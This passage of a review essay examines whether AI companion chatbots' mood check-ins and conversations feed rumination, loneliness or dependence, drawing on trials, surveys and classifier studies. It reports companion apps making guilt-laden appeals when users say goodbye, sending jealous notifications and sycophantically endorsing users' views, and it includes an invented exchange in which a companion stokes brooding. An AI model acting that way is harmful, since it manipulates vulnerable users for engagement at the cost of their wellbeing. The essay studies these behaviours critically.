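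After six weeks, the app group scored 2.92 points lower on rumination than the waiting group (95% interval 0.28 to 5.57), on a scale from 22 to 88. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation in this sample, and less than the 4 points Edge had set in advance as the smallest clinically important difference. The app group also had less worry and better wellbeing. Roughly half of the gap in rumination came from a slight rise in the waiting group's average score.

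Because users got the exercises along with the tracker, the trial cannot show what the tracker contributed. According to the trial's protocol, *Reducing worry and rumination in young adults via a mobile phone app*, the tracker was meant to help users link their worry and rumination to where they were, who they were with and what they were doing. These concrete questions are the kind Watkins's theory favours. They fit his theory because he helped design the trial and developed the therapy behind the app, from which he earns royalties.

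Participants often named the mood tracker as one of the app's benefits, though nine comments were complaints about too many notifications. On average, participants rated their mood on only 8 of 42 days, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of answering five prompts every day.

Wang and Miller (2023), in *Assessment and Disruption of Ruminative Episodes to Enhance Mobile Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, asked 18 adults in treatment for depression to report episodes of rumination five times a day for 35 days. Nine also received exercises on their phones. Between the first week and the last, the number of episodes fell by about 25 in that group and rose by 1.4 in the nine who only recorded them. Five weeks of recording does not seem to have caused a large increase, but a pilot with nine people per group could easily miss a smaller one. It could also miss any effect that had already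 appeared in the first week.

### Rumination over stored data

Rumination is also a concern in personal informatics, the study of tools that people use to collect and examine data about themselves. Such tools can help people reflect, but Eikey, Caldeira and colleagues (2021) argue that this reflection sometimes turns into a cycle of negative thoughts and emotions. They define rumination as anxious, persistent thinking about negative aspects of oneself. This definition is broader than Nolen-Hoeksema's because it does not require a depressed mood, so it could include someone who feels fine until they look at their data.

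Eikey and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how often this happens. They want researchers and designers to consider rumination when they study, build or promote self-tracking tools. The app trials mostly tested the effect of answering questions, but a stored record gives users another way to ruminate. One user might open a chart of a bad month to see whether the low days followed nights with little sleep, while another might keep scrolling back through it to find out when their life went wrong. A company that only counted how often people opened the chart would count both as engaged.

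## What a companion's check-ins add

Psychologists call it co-rumination when people ruminate together. For example, two friends might spend every lunch break for a month discussing why one friend's relationship ended, what it means and how awful it feels. Co-rumination is relevant to the third premise of the argument for harm, that a companion's questions and replies push people further towards self-judgement or rumination.

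*Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (Rose, 2002) combined two earlier findings, that friends grow closer by telling each other personal things and that people who dwell on their problems tend to have emotional difficulties. Rose surveyed 608 pupils in third to ninth grade, roughly 8 to 15 years old. Those who co-ruminated more, dwelling on problems together with friends, tended to have closer friendships but also more distress. *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (Calmes and Roberts, 2008) reported that co-rumination helped explain why girls were both more distressed than boys and more satisfied with their friendships.

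Unhappy pupils have more to talk about, so the survey cannot show that co-rumination caused their distress. *Reconceptualizing Co-rumination* (2026) recommends looking beyond a simple trade-off between closeness and distress and studying how co-rumination differs between people and settings. But if the trade-off applies to chatbots, users could grow fonder of a companion while its conversations made them feel worse, and satisfaction ratings would not reveal the problem.

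A chatbot has no troubles of its own, so only the user's problems come up. *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate* criticises studies that give a pair of people one joint score, because this hides what each person contributes. With a chatbot, researchers can isolate the chatbot's contribution by changing only its replies.

### Features that could prolong rumination

Friends eventually get tired, have to leave or want to talk about something else, but an AI companion has none of these reasons to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists limitless conversation topics among the features that draw people into long sessions.

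For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared extracts from their chats. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, described his feelings at its request and felt better. The companion then asked, "Tell me more about how you're feeling now?" and suggested possible answers. This gave him a reason to keep examining his mood after it had improved. Another participant recalled that her companion asked a new question every time she said something.

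Chatbots asked such questions before the current companions existed. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* sorted 3,108 replies about depression from SimSimi, an older chatbot for casual conversation. Open-ended questions such as "Why are you sad? Talk to me." made up 21.8% of the replies, while 7.1% offered a solution. The researchers classed these questions as therapeutic communication. They may be therapeutic for someone who has never told anyone how they feel, but they invite someone who already broods every evening to keep brooding.

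Chatbots also tend to agree with users or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In a conversation about feelings, this can mean accepting the user's account of what went wrong and who is to blame. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust its judgement more and asked for it more often.

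Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured how a chatbot's role affects this kind of agreement. They had a version of GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the user's view of causes or of other people's conduct). The table shows how much each role changed the scores compared with no role, in standard deviations.

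| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Companions usually play a friend or partner, so the results for the friend role are more relevant. The changes are modest. Overall, each form of reframing appeared in at least 68% of replies, while no form of endorsement appeared in more than 40%. A chatbot playing a friend therefore often offers another point of view, but less strongly than one playing a therapist.

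Users may not notice the difference. When Chi and colleagues showed some of the replies to 94 American adults, the majority identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both found. The adults rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. Endorsement is also hard for experts to judge, since the two raters agreed on it much less than on soothing.

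Replies to people who were venting contained 0.31 standard deviations more endorsement than replies to people who wanted advice. Venting may also be more common than asking for advice when people are most distressed. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, 44% had used it to vent and 19% had asked it for advice.

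Chi and colleagues scored only the first reply to each post and did not measure how replies affected anyone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it than those who used a less agreeable one. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person less often. An unrepaired quarrel could leave someone with more to brood about, but the study did not measure rumination.

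A companion that remembers past conversations could remind the user of a problem they had stopped thinking about. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days earlier, or even much longer ago, which made her feel that it cared. But a companion can also bring up an old humiliation this way. The effect probably depends largely on what it brings up. Reminding a user that they meant to phone their landlord may help them solve a problem with their flat, but reminding them how hopeless they felt about it may only bring back the feeling.

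### Replies that could interrupt it

The therapist's replies in the Reddit experiment were more soothing than the default ones and also contained more reframing, so a chatbot can comfort people while questioning their view of events. A two-sentence instruction produced this change. If companions encourage brooding by agreeing too readily, developers may be able to reduce the problem without building a new model.

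*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) describes a chatbot that questions people about a stressful situation until they find another way to see it. It is instructed not to give advice or supply the new interpretation itself, which makes it harder for it to impose a cheerful reading that the user doesn't believe. But the user has to think of an alternative while upset, when rumination makes this hardest.

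Other chatbots give more direct help. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders described how they used chatbots. One said that ChatGPT broke their stress down into reasons not to worry, ways to understand it and ways to deal with it. Another recalled a conversation that brought up whether they had spoken to anyone else. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports on five studies comparing supportive messages from people and from AI. Specific, actionable guidance improved both kinds of message.

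Venting to a chatbot can also bring relief. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, reports that venting reduced negative feelings more when people felt medium- to high-arousal emotions such as anger. But PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* reports that for lower-arousal feelings such as sadness, venting to AI helped no more than writing in a journal, and that it did not make people less lonely. Sadness is the feeling most closely tied to rumination, so a benefit there would have been the best evidence against the third premise. Relief right after a conversation is also compatible with co-rumination, which friends presumably keep up partly because it feels good.

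Fakouri, Khodabakhshi-Koolaee and colleagues compared rumination in 15 students who had eight structured sessions with ChatGPT and 15 who had none. The sessions covered mindfulness, problem-solving and how to avoid slipping back into rumination. The study tested a chatbot as a treatment, so it cannot show whether an ordinary companion, with no such programme, causes rumination.

### Trials of chatbots that check in

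Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College, combined regular prompts with therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, which sent them daily prompts, and the rest to a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users answered prompts about how they were feeling or started conversations themselves when they needed to talk.

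In a trial of Therabot, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. This figure compares symptoms before and after using the chatbot, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. The trial is still evidence that daily questions from a chatbot don't necessarily make depressed people worse.

A trial that compares a therapy chatbot with a waiting list cannot show that the chatbot's check-ins helped. People on the waiting list went without the check-ins, but they also had no therapeutic conversation and nothing to turn to at night. If the therapy improved symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations and the check-ins worsened them by 0.1, the trial would show a benefit of 0.3, and the check-ins would appear to be part of a successful treatment. Isolating their effect would require a trial in which everyone used the same chatbot but only half received check-ins.

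Other trials have the same limitation. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found that people who used chatbots that generate their own replies had fewer depressive symptoms than comparison groups, with an SMD of −0.27 (95% interval −0.49 to −0.05). For chatbots that select from stored replies, the SMD was −0.25 (−0.38 to −0.13). Generated replies did not lead to noticeably worse results, although they might seem more likely to drift into co-rumination. However, all of these chatbots delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which gives a conversation direction.

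In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, depressive symptoms fell significantly over three weeks both in people who used a therapy chatbot and in people who used a general one, ChatGPT, compared with a group that used neither. A chatbot may therefore not need a therapy programme to avoid doing harm, at least over a period that short.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a companion's check-ins. For four weeks, 60 adults had a session with a chatbot every two days. At each session they wrote about a recent stressful situation, then rated their mood before and after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with all participants, and for one of the two groups it also used data from a ring that recorded sleep, heart rate and activity.

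Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the group with rings and by 3.6% in the group without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average stress rose in neither group, which suggests that talking repeatedly about stressors with a chatbot that remembers them isn't bad for most people. But everyone had the sessions, so stress might have fallen further without them. Participants reported no psychiatric diagnosis, and they joined a group by answering one of two flyers, one of which offered the ring.

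The chatbot also behaved differently from many companions. Its sessions were two days apart, and when it gave advice, it recommended a single skill from a list of 48 and explained how to use it. The study therefore supports brief check-ins that can lead to a specific action, but it provides less evidence about a companion that keeps asking how the user feels.

### Whom a check-in serves

Therapy researchers want their participants' symptoms to ease. The maker of a commercial companion may want that too, but it earns money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which all depend on people continuing to use the app. A check-in can serve both aims, and the user cannot tell from its wording which one led the company to send it.

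Companies' priorities are easier to see when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps answered 1,200 goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional appeal, such as implying that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, made no such appeals, so the technology does not make them unavoidable.

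The researchers had GPT-4o write the users' messages, and each goodbye came after only four exchanges. Real users often leave without saying goodbye. Across the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, the share containing a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was higher in longer conversations.

They then tested whether the appeals work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. On average, people who got the neutral farewell sent 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger helped explain why people answered manipulative replies in general. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of conversations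 that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

None of the five replies asked about the user's mood. A question like "Before you go, how are you really feeling?" might keep people talking in a similar way, because it also calls for an answer and seems rude to ignore. A company might still have reason to avoid such tactics, since in a later experiment they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

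Apps also try to bring back people who have already left. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five popular companion apps, including Replika, in November 2025. They left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications and then sent a message. All five apps encouraged users to return regularly, for example by expressing worry about their absence or sending unprompted messages. Replika and two others also gave a daily reward of in-app currency. When the researchers told the chatbots that they were going to cancel and delete the app, Replika and Linky expressed concern for them. Someone who had received months of caring check-ins might find that concern hard to dismiss.

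Unprompted messages can also sound jealous. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study visited her boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of with it. She disliked them, but a lonelier user might have gone back to the app. Such messages discourage the human contact that a helpful check-in would suggest.

Meta's plans for its chatbots combine the two aims. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* relays a Business Insider report on guidelines for a project to train chatbots to follow up on earlier conversations. According to the guidelines, the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". Fortune (2025) later described Meta's first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of its core advertising business, which gives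 the company another reason to want users to chat more.

According to Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend*, the project's chatbots could follow up only if the user had started the chat and exchanged at least five messages within two weeks. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another. The article's example of a follow-up is a friendly greeting with an offer of film suggestions, not a question about mood.

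A commercial motive does not make a message harmful, because a company could keep its subscribers by asking a useful question at a good time. The motive matters most when the user's and the company's interests differ, such as when a user says "I'm fine now" and the best response would be to end the conversation.

### Two illustrative check-ins

The two exchanges below are invented, and their likely effects are predictions from research on rumination. In both, Dana told her companion on Monday that her friend Priya had not invited her to a party. It is now Thursday evening, and Dana is cooking.

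The exchange likely to feed brooding starts with a notification from the companion: "I've been thinking about what Priya did to you. Does it still hurt?" Dana had not thought about the party all day, but she answers that she supposes it does. The companion replies that it's bound to hurt because Priya has never valued her, and asks why she thinks people keep leaving her out. Dana had mentioned only one party, but now she looks for a pattern and remembers a school trip and a former flatmate. The companion says that it would never treat her that way and asks what happened with the flatmate. When Dana writes that her dinner is burning, the companion asks her to tell it one more thing first.

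In the exchange likely to end the brooding, the companion starts with something Dana had planned: "You were going to message Priya this week. Do you still want to, or shall we leave it?" If she chose to leave it, the companion would drop the subject. Dana replies that she feels stupid about the whole thing. The companion says that being left out stings, and asks what Priya actually told her about the party. Dana remembers that it was for people from Priya's office. The companion asks whether that changes how she sees it, and she says a little. It suggests asking Priya to meet for coffee at the weekend. Dana messages Priya and tells the companion she has done so. The companion wishes her a good evening and asks nothing more.

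## How users of companion chatbots fare over time

The last premise of the argument for harm was that mood tracking by a companion does lasting harm that outweighs its benefits. Several research groups have followed chatbot users for weeks or months, but they studied companionship and personal disclosure as a whole, not mood tracking. Any decline in users' wellbeing might therefore have had causes other than the check-ins.

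### A survey of Character.AI users

Character.AI users chat with characters that they or other users have created. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used it for more than a month. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Participants rated their life satisfaction, pleasant and unpleasant feelings, loneliness, support from others and sense of belonging from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. Some participants, 237 in all, also donated chat logs containing 464,687 messages.

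Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers therefore measured companionship by people's main reason for use, by how they described the chatbot and by the share of their logged conversations that were companionable. On all three measures, more companionship went with lower wellbeing. The largest gap was on the first measure, where people who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than everyone else (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The paper describes its coefficients as standardised, but its other figures suggest that wellbeing was still on the seven-point scale.

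Heavier use in general went with higher wellbeing. The researchers measured intensity of use by the time people spent, the number of chatbots they confided in and how attached they felt. Among people who had not come mainly for companionship, each standard deviation of intensity went with wellbeing 0.30 points higher. Among those who had, the estimate was 0.31 points lower than that:

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

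Zhang and colleagues correctly report that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. The link was stronger because, among people who used chatbots for other purposes, intensive users felt better than light users. Intensive companionship users felt no worse than light companionship users.

Willingness to disclose personal matters showed a different pattern. It went with slightly higher wellbeing in most users, by 0.08 points per standard deviation, but with lower wellbeing in companionship users:

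0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

This is the survey's most relevant result for mood tracking, because a check-in invites people to disclose how they feel. But the result depends on the roughly 130 people who gave companionship as their main reason, and it was not significant when the researchers used people's descriptions instead. The logs also suggest that people may disclose more because they are already distressed. Of the conversations in which people disclosed most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

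The survey also asked how many relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, were more willing to disclose and had lower wellbeing. The gap in wellbeing between companionship users and other people was about the same whatever the size of their networks. If chatbots made up for missing friends, companionship users should have compared better among people with few friends.

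*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a summary of the paper by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. The paper's coefficients contradict this. People with small networks had lower wellbeing overall, but the intensive users among them were better off than the light users. Each standard deviation of intensity went with wellbeing 0.36 points higher for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, compared with 0.14 points higher for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger.

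A survey at a single point in time cannot show whether companionship lowered anyone's wellbeing, because lonely people may be more likely to seek it. Suppose that chatbots have no effect at all on 1,000 people. Of these, 200 are lonely and have an average wellbeing of 3.5, while the other 800 average 5. If 80 people from each group use a chatbot for companionship, the users' average is:

(80 × 3.5 + 80 × 5) ÷ 160 = 4.25

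The 840 people who don't use a companion chatbot average about 4.79. The gap of 0.54 points is slightly larger than the gap in the survey, and the chatbot caused none of it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways, but the result depends on which factors they hold constant. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 0.48 points when they held intensity of use constant, and 0.22 points when they held network size constant instead.

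### The follow-up a year later

Following people over time can help show what came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and questioned 439 of them again about a year later.

People's wellbeing at the start was by far the best predictor of their wellbeing at the end. After accounting for this and for later chatbot use, the researchers detected no direct link between later wellbeing and intensity of use, companionship or disclosure at the start.

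The study's evidence of harm comes from an indirect route. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, with a coefficient of 0.42. Those who used them intensively at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing than their starting point would predict, with a coefficient of −0.08. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

0.42 × −0.08 ≈ −0.03

Someone who started one standard deviation above average in intensity would therefore be expected to end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route, or about a quarter of a point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 8 points.

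The second of those coefficients is for chatbot use and wellbeing measured in the same survey, so it does not show which affected the other. A woman whose marriage ended during the year might have become unhappy and then started talking to a chatbot every night. Zhang and colleagues replaced later use with simulated figures for use between the two surveys. The association stayed negative but weakened as the simulated figures moved closer to people's use at the start. Recent use might matter more than earlier use, but the same pattern would appear if unhappiness led people to use chatbots.

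The researchers propose that chatbots lower wellbeing by taking time away from other people. At the second survey, intensive users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The indirect association through time with others was about −0.02, less than a third of the total. The remaining direct association was larger, at −0.06, but not statistically significant. According to the abstract, however, reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The researchers asked about time with others only at the second survey, so intensive users may have cut back on seeing people or may always have seen few.

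Drop-out is a further problem, because 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and could no longer be contacted. About 92% of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still contact took part again. This makes the drop-out less worrying, since few people seem to have refused because of how they felt.

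Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not, and more of them were single. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes everyone who later dropped out, so the difference does not by itself mean that satisfaction declined. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted the results for it, but this adjustment is only as good as the information used to make the estimates. If many people left Prolific because they had found a sociable new job, for example, the second survey would have missed some of the users who were doing best.

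The study also found that people's reasons for using chatbots change. Of the 331 people still using them at the second survey, 173 had described a companionable relationship at the start, and 217 did a year later. Intensive use at the start predicted more companionship later. Someone who installs an app for entertainment could therefore come to treat it as a companion, and researchers would miss this if they only asked why people started.

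### Four surveys of loneliness

Surveying people only twice makes it hard to tell whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. It found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later.

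The second link, from chatbot use to loneliness, depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. Chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation when they measured it with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected, though feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use. A single question is a noisy measure, so its result is less certain. But Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, so it may respond too slowly to show a change within a year. They call their analyses exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

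Most of the 2,149 participants were not devoted users of companion apps. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that only 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one survey, and this included asking for advice on life decisions. All four surveys were completed by 979 participants.

Selection can bias the results even when a study measures everything repeatedly. Suppose a man's closest friend moves away in January. By April he feels somewhat isolated and starts talking to a chatbot, and by August, as his friend calls less often, he feels lonelier. The chatbot use came before the increase in loneliness, but the friend's departure caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups, moves and becoming a parent, which should catch some of these causes but would miss a friendship that slowly fades. Breakups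 predicted weaker social connection four months later, but not more chatbot use.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Random assignment removes the problem of selection. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 people, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned each participant to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people, who were to talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day.

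The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these. Whatever their assigned condition, people who chose to spend more time using the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence and problematic use.

The result on discussing personal matters is stronger evidence than the association with time spent. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters or not, but they chose how long to stay. Lonely people may have stayed longer because they were lonely, so the association with time has the same weakness as the surveys.

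The most useful comparison for mood tracking is between people who discussed personal matters every day and people who discussed non-personal ones. The trial had a fair chance of showing whether talking to a chatbot about oneself quickly makes most people lonelier, so its result is some evidence against reading the Character.AI survey's finding on disclosure as cause and effect. But the trial did not measure depression or rumination, and four weeks may be too short for friendships to suffer. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial also could not reveal an effect they shared.

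*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same 981 people. It reports whether participants said they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, and the table shows how their answers changed over the 28 days.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | −10.3% | +11.6% |
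| Anything | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal matters | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the conversations probably caused the differences between the rows, although the article gives no significance test for these differences. Shi and colleagues explain the differences as path dependence, in which an early choice makes the same choice more likely later. Someone who asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email may mention that they are upset, get a kinder reply than they expected and go back to ChatGPT the next time they feel that way. Friends, who may be asleep or busy, then get fewer chances to help.

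The article's evidence covers only the first part of this process. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated preferences may not match their behavior, and the trial found no significant difference between the groups in time spent with other people. A shift in preference is also not necessarily harmful. Some participants may not have known before the trial that a chatbot could help with a personal problem, and learning this would raise their preference for AI without making them lose a friend. The harm would come later, if they stopped confiding in people who could have helped them more.

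### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Researchers can also get closer to cause and effect by comparing people before and after they start using a companion chatbot, alongside similar people who never do. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified people who wrote about "my Replika" and collected everything those people posted in the year before and the year after their first post on a Replika forum.

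The researchers compared Replika users with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI. To make the groups similar, they matched users by earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users. Software then estimated how much of each person's writing expressed loneliness or symptoms of poor mental health. The table shows the estimated difference between Replika users and each comparison group.

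| Language in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2% (not significant) | −20% | +10% (not significant) |

The first two rows show large relative differences in language that is uncommon in most people's posts. A second method, which compared changes over time, gave increases of 0.44 to 0.58 for loneliness and 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal thoughts. These appear to be percentage points, which would mean roughly one extra post in every 70 to 230. The before-and-after figures also suggest that loneliness hardly rose among Replika users. Most of the difference came from a fall in loneliness in the comparison groups.

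The study's design could also have produced some of the increase. Each person's starting date was when they first posted on a Replika forum, not when they first used the app. People on those forums often discuss loneliness, because it is a common reason for trying Replika. If the researchers counted those posts, as their description suggests, a person could seem lonelier just because they had found a place to talk about it. Some people may also have used Replika contentedly for months and posted only when something went wrong.

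Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. Many valued having somewhere to speak without being judged. Some said the conversations had made them more confident with people, while others described withdrawing or relying on the app too much. One participant, whose girlfriend had died, had chosen a celebrity character who reminded them of her. Someone in that position might well write more about grief and loneliness over the following year, with or without a chatbot. Matching people on their earlier posts would not account for this if the death happened shortly before they started using the app.

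### Relief tonight and loneliness next year

Short experiments have found more favourable results than the surveys. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a person did. This is compatible with the evidence of later decline, because a conversation can help for an evening and still contribute to harm that builds up over months.

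Imagine a man whose loneliness is usually 6 out of 10 in the evening. Talking to a companion brings it down to 4, but by the next evening it is back at 6. Because his evenings are now bearable, he stops going to a weekly pub quiz, and his usual level rises by 0.1 points a month. After a year it is 7.2, and a conversation brings it down to 5.2. Surveys before and after each conversation would show a two-point drop every time, while yearly surveys taken before he opened the app would show that he had become 1.2 points lonelier. He might sincerely defend the app because he remembers feeling better after every conversation.

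Researchers have made the same point by comparing companions to snacks. One of the Character.AI researchers calls AI companionship a "social snack", according to Stanford HAI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* discusses Folk and Dunn's findings. Just as a snack does little harm to someone who still eats dinner, a companion should do little harm by this route to someone who still sees their friends. A companion that encouraged its user to go to the quiz might reduce loneliness in both the short and the long run.

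The harm from using a companion chatbot also depends on what the conversation replaces. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had participants spend two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot called Sam, messaging a randomly chosen first-year university student, or writing short journal entries. The researchers designed Sam using findings from relationship science, but talking to it did not bring the same psychological benefits as talking to the student. People who message a companion instead of another student may therefore miss some of these benefits, even if each conversation feels good, though they have less to lose if they would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

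## Inferring mood from conversation

People often reveal how they feel before a chatbot asks. Someone who types "can't face work again" at three in the morning gives the software a clue to their mood. A companion that relies on such clues instead of check-ins avoids the risk that asking about mood will make people dwell on it. But its estimate may be wrong, and users may not know that their mood is being estimated.

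### How a classifier labels a conversation

A classifier is software that sorts things into categories. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe a set of 25 classifiers for emotional conversations. Each one is a written question that a language model answers about part or all of a conversation. For example, one asks whether the chatbot used a pet name such as "honey", and the model answers yes, no or unsure. The full process has five steps:

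1. Software sets aside conversations that are not in English.
2. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt and dependence on the chatbot.
3. If any of these finds something, narrower classifiers linked to it check individual messages. Twelve of them cover the user's messages, six cover the chatbot's, and two cover a message together with its reply.
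4. If a narrower classifier gives a positive answer for even one message, the whole conversation gets that label.
5. The researchers calculate what share of each user's conversations got each label.

The fourth step causes trouble in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels one message in 100, and its errors are independent. In a conversation with 50 messages, the chance of at least one wrong label is:

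1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. When they analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole instead of message by message.

In OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), most of the heavy users studied rarely triggered most classifiers, while a small number triggered them in over half of their conversations. The labels seem meaningful, since people who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey triggered the broad classifiers more often. But only about 400 users had both survey answers and enough conversations in English, and the researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. The paper calls the classifiers imperfect and warns that they may miss important nuances.

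Phang and colleagues treat their results as descriptive statistics, not as precise descriptions of individual conversations. Errors about individual users matter less when researchers compare thousands of people than when a companion changes its reply because one user seems sad.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three serious problems.

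| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The first row's figure for users counts only explicit signs, but its figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people are counted in more than one row. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning. With 900 million weekly users, that comes to 1.35 million people a week.

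OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot. Suppose that only 0.05% of users really show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else would report:

(0.0005 × 0.90) + (0.9995 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%

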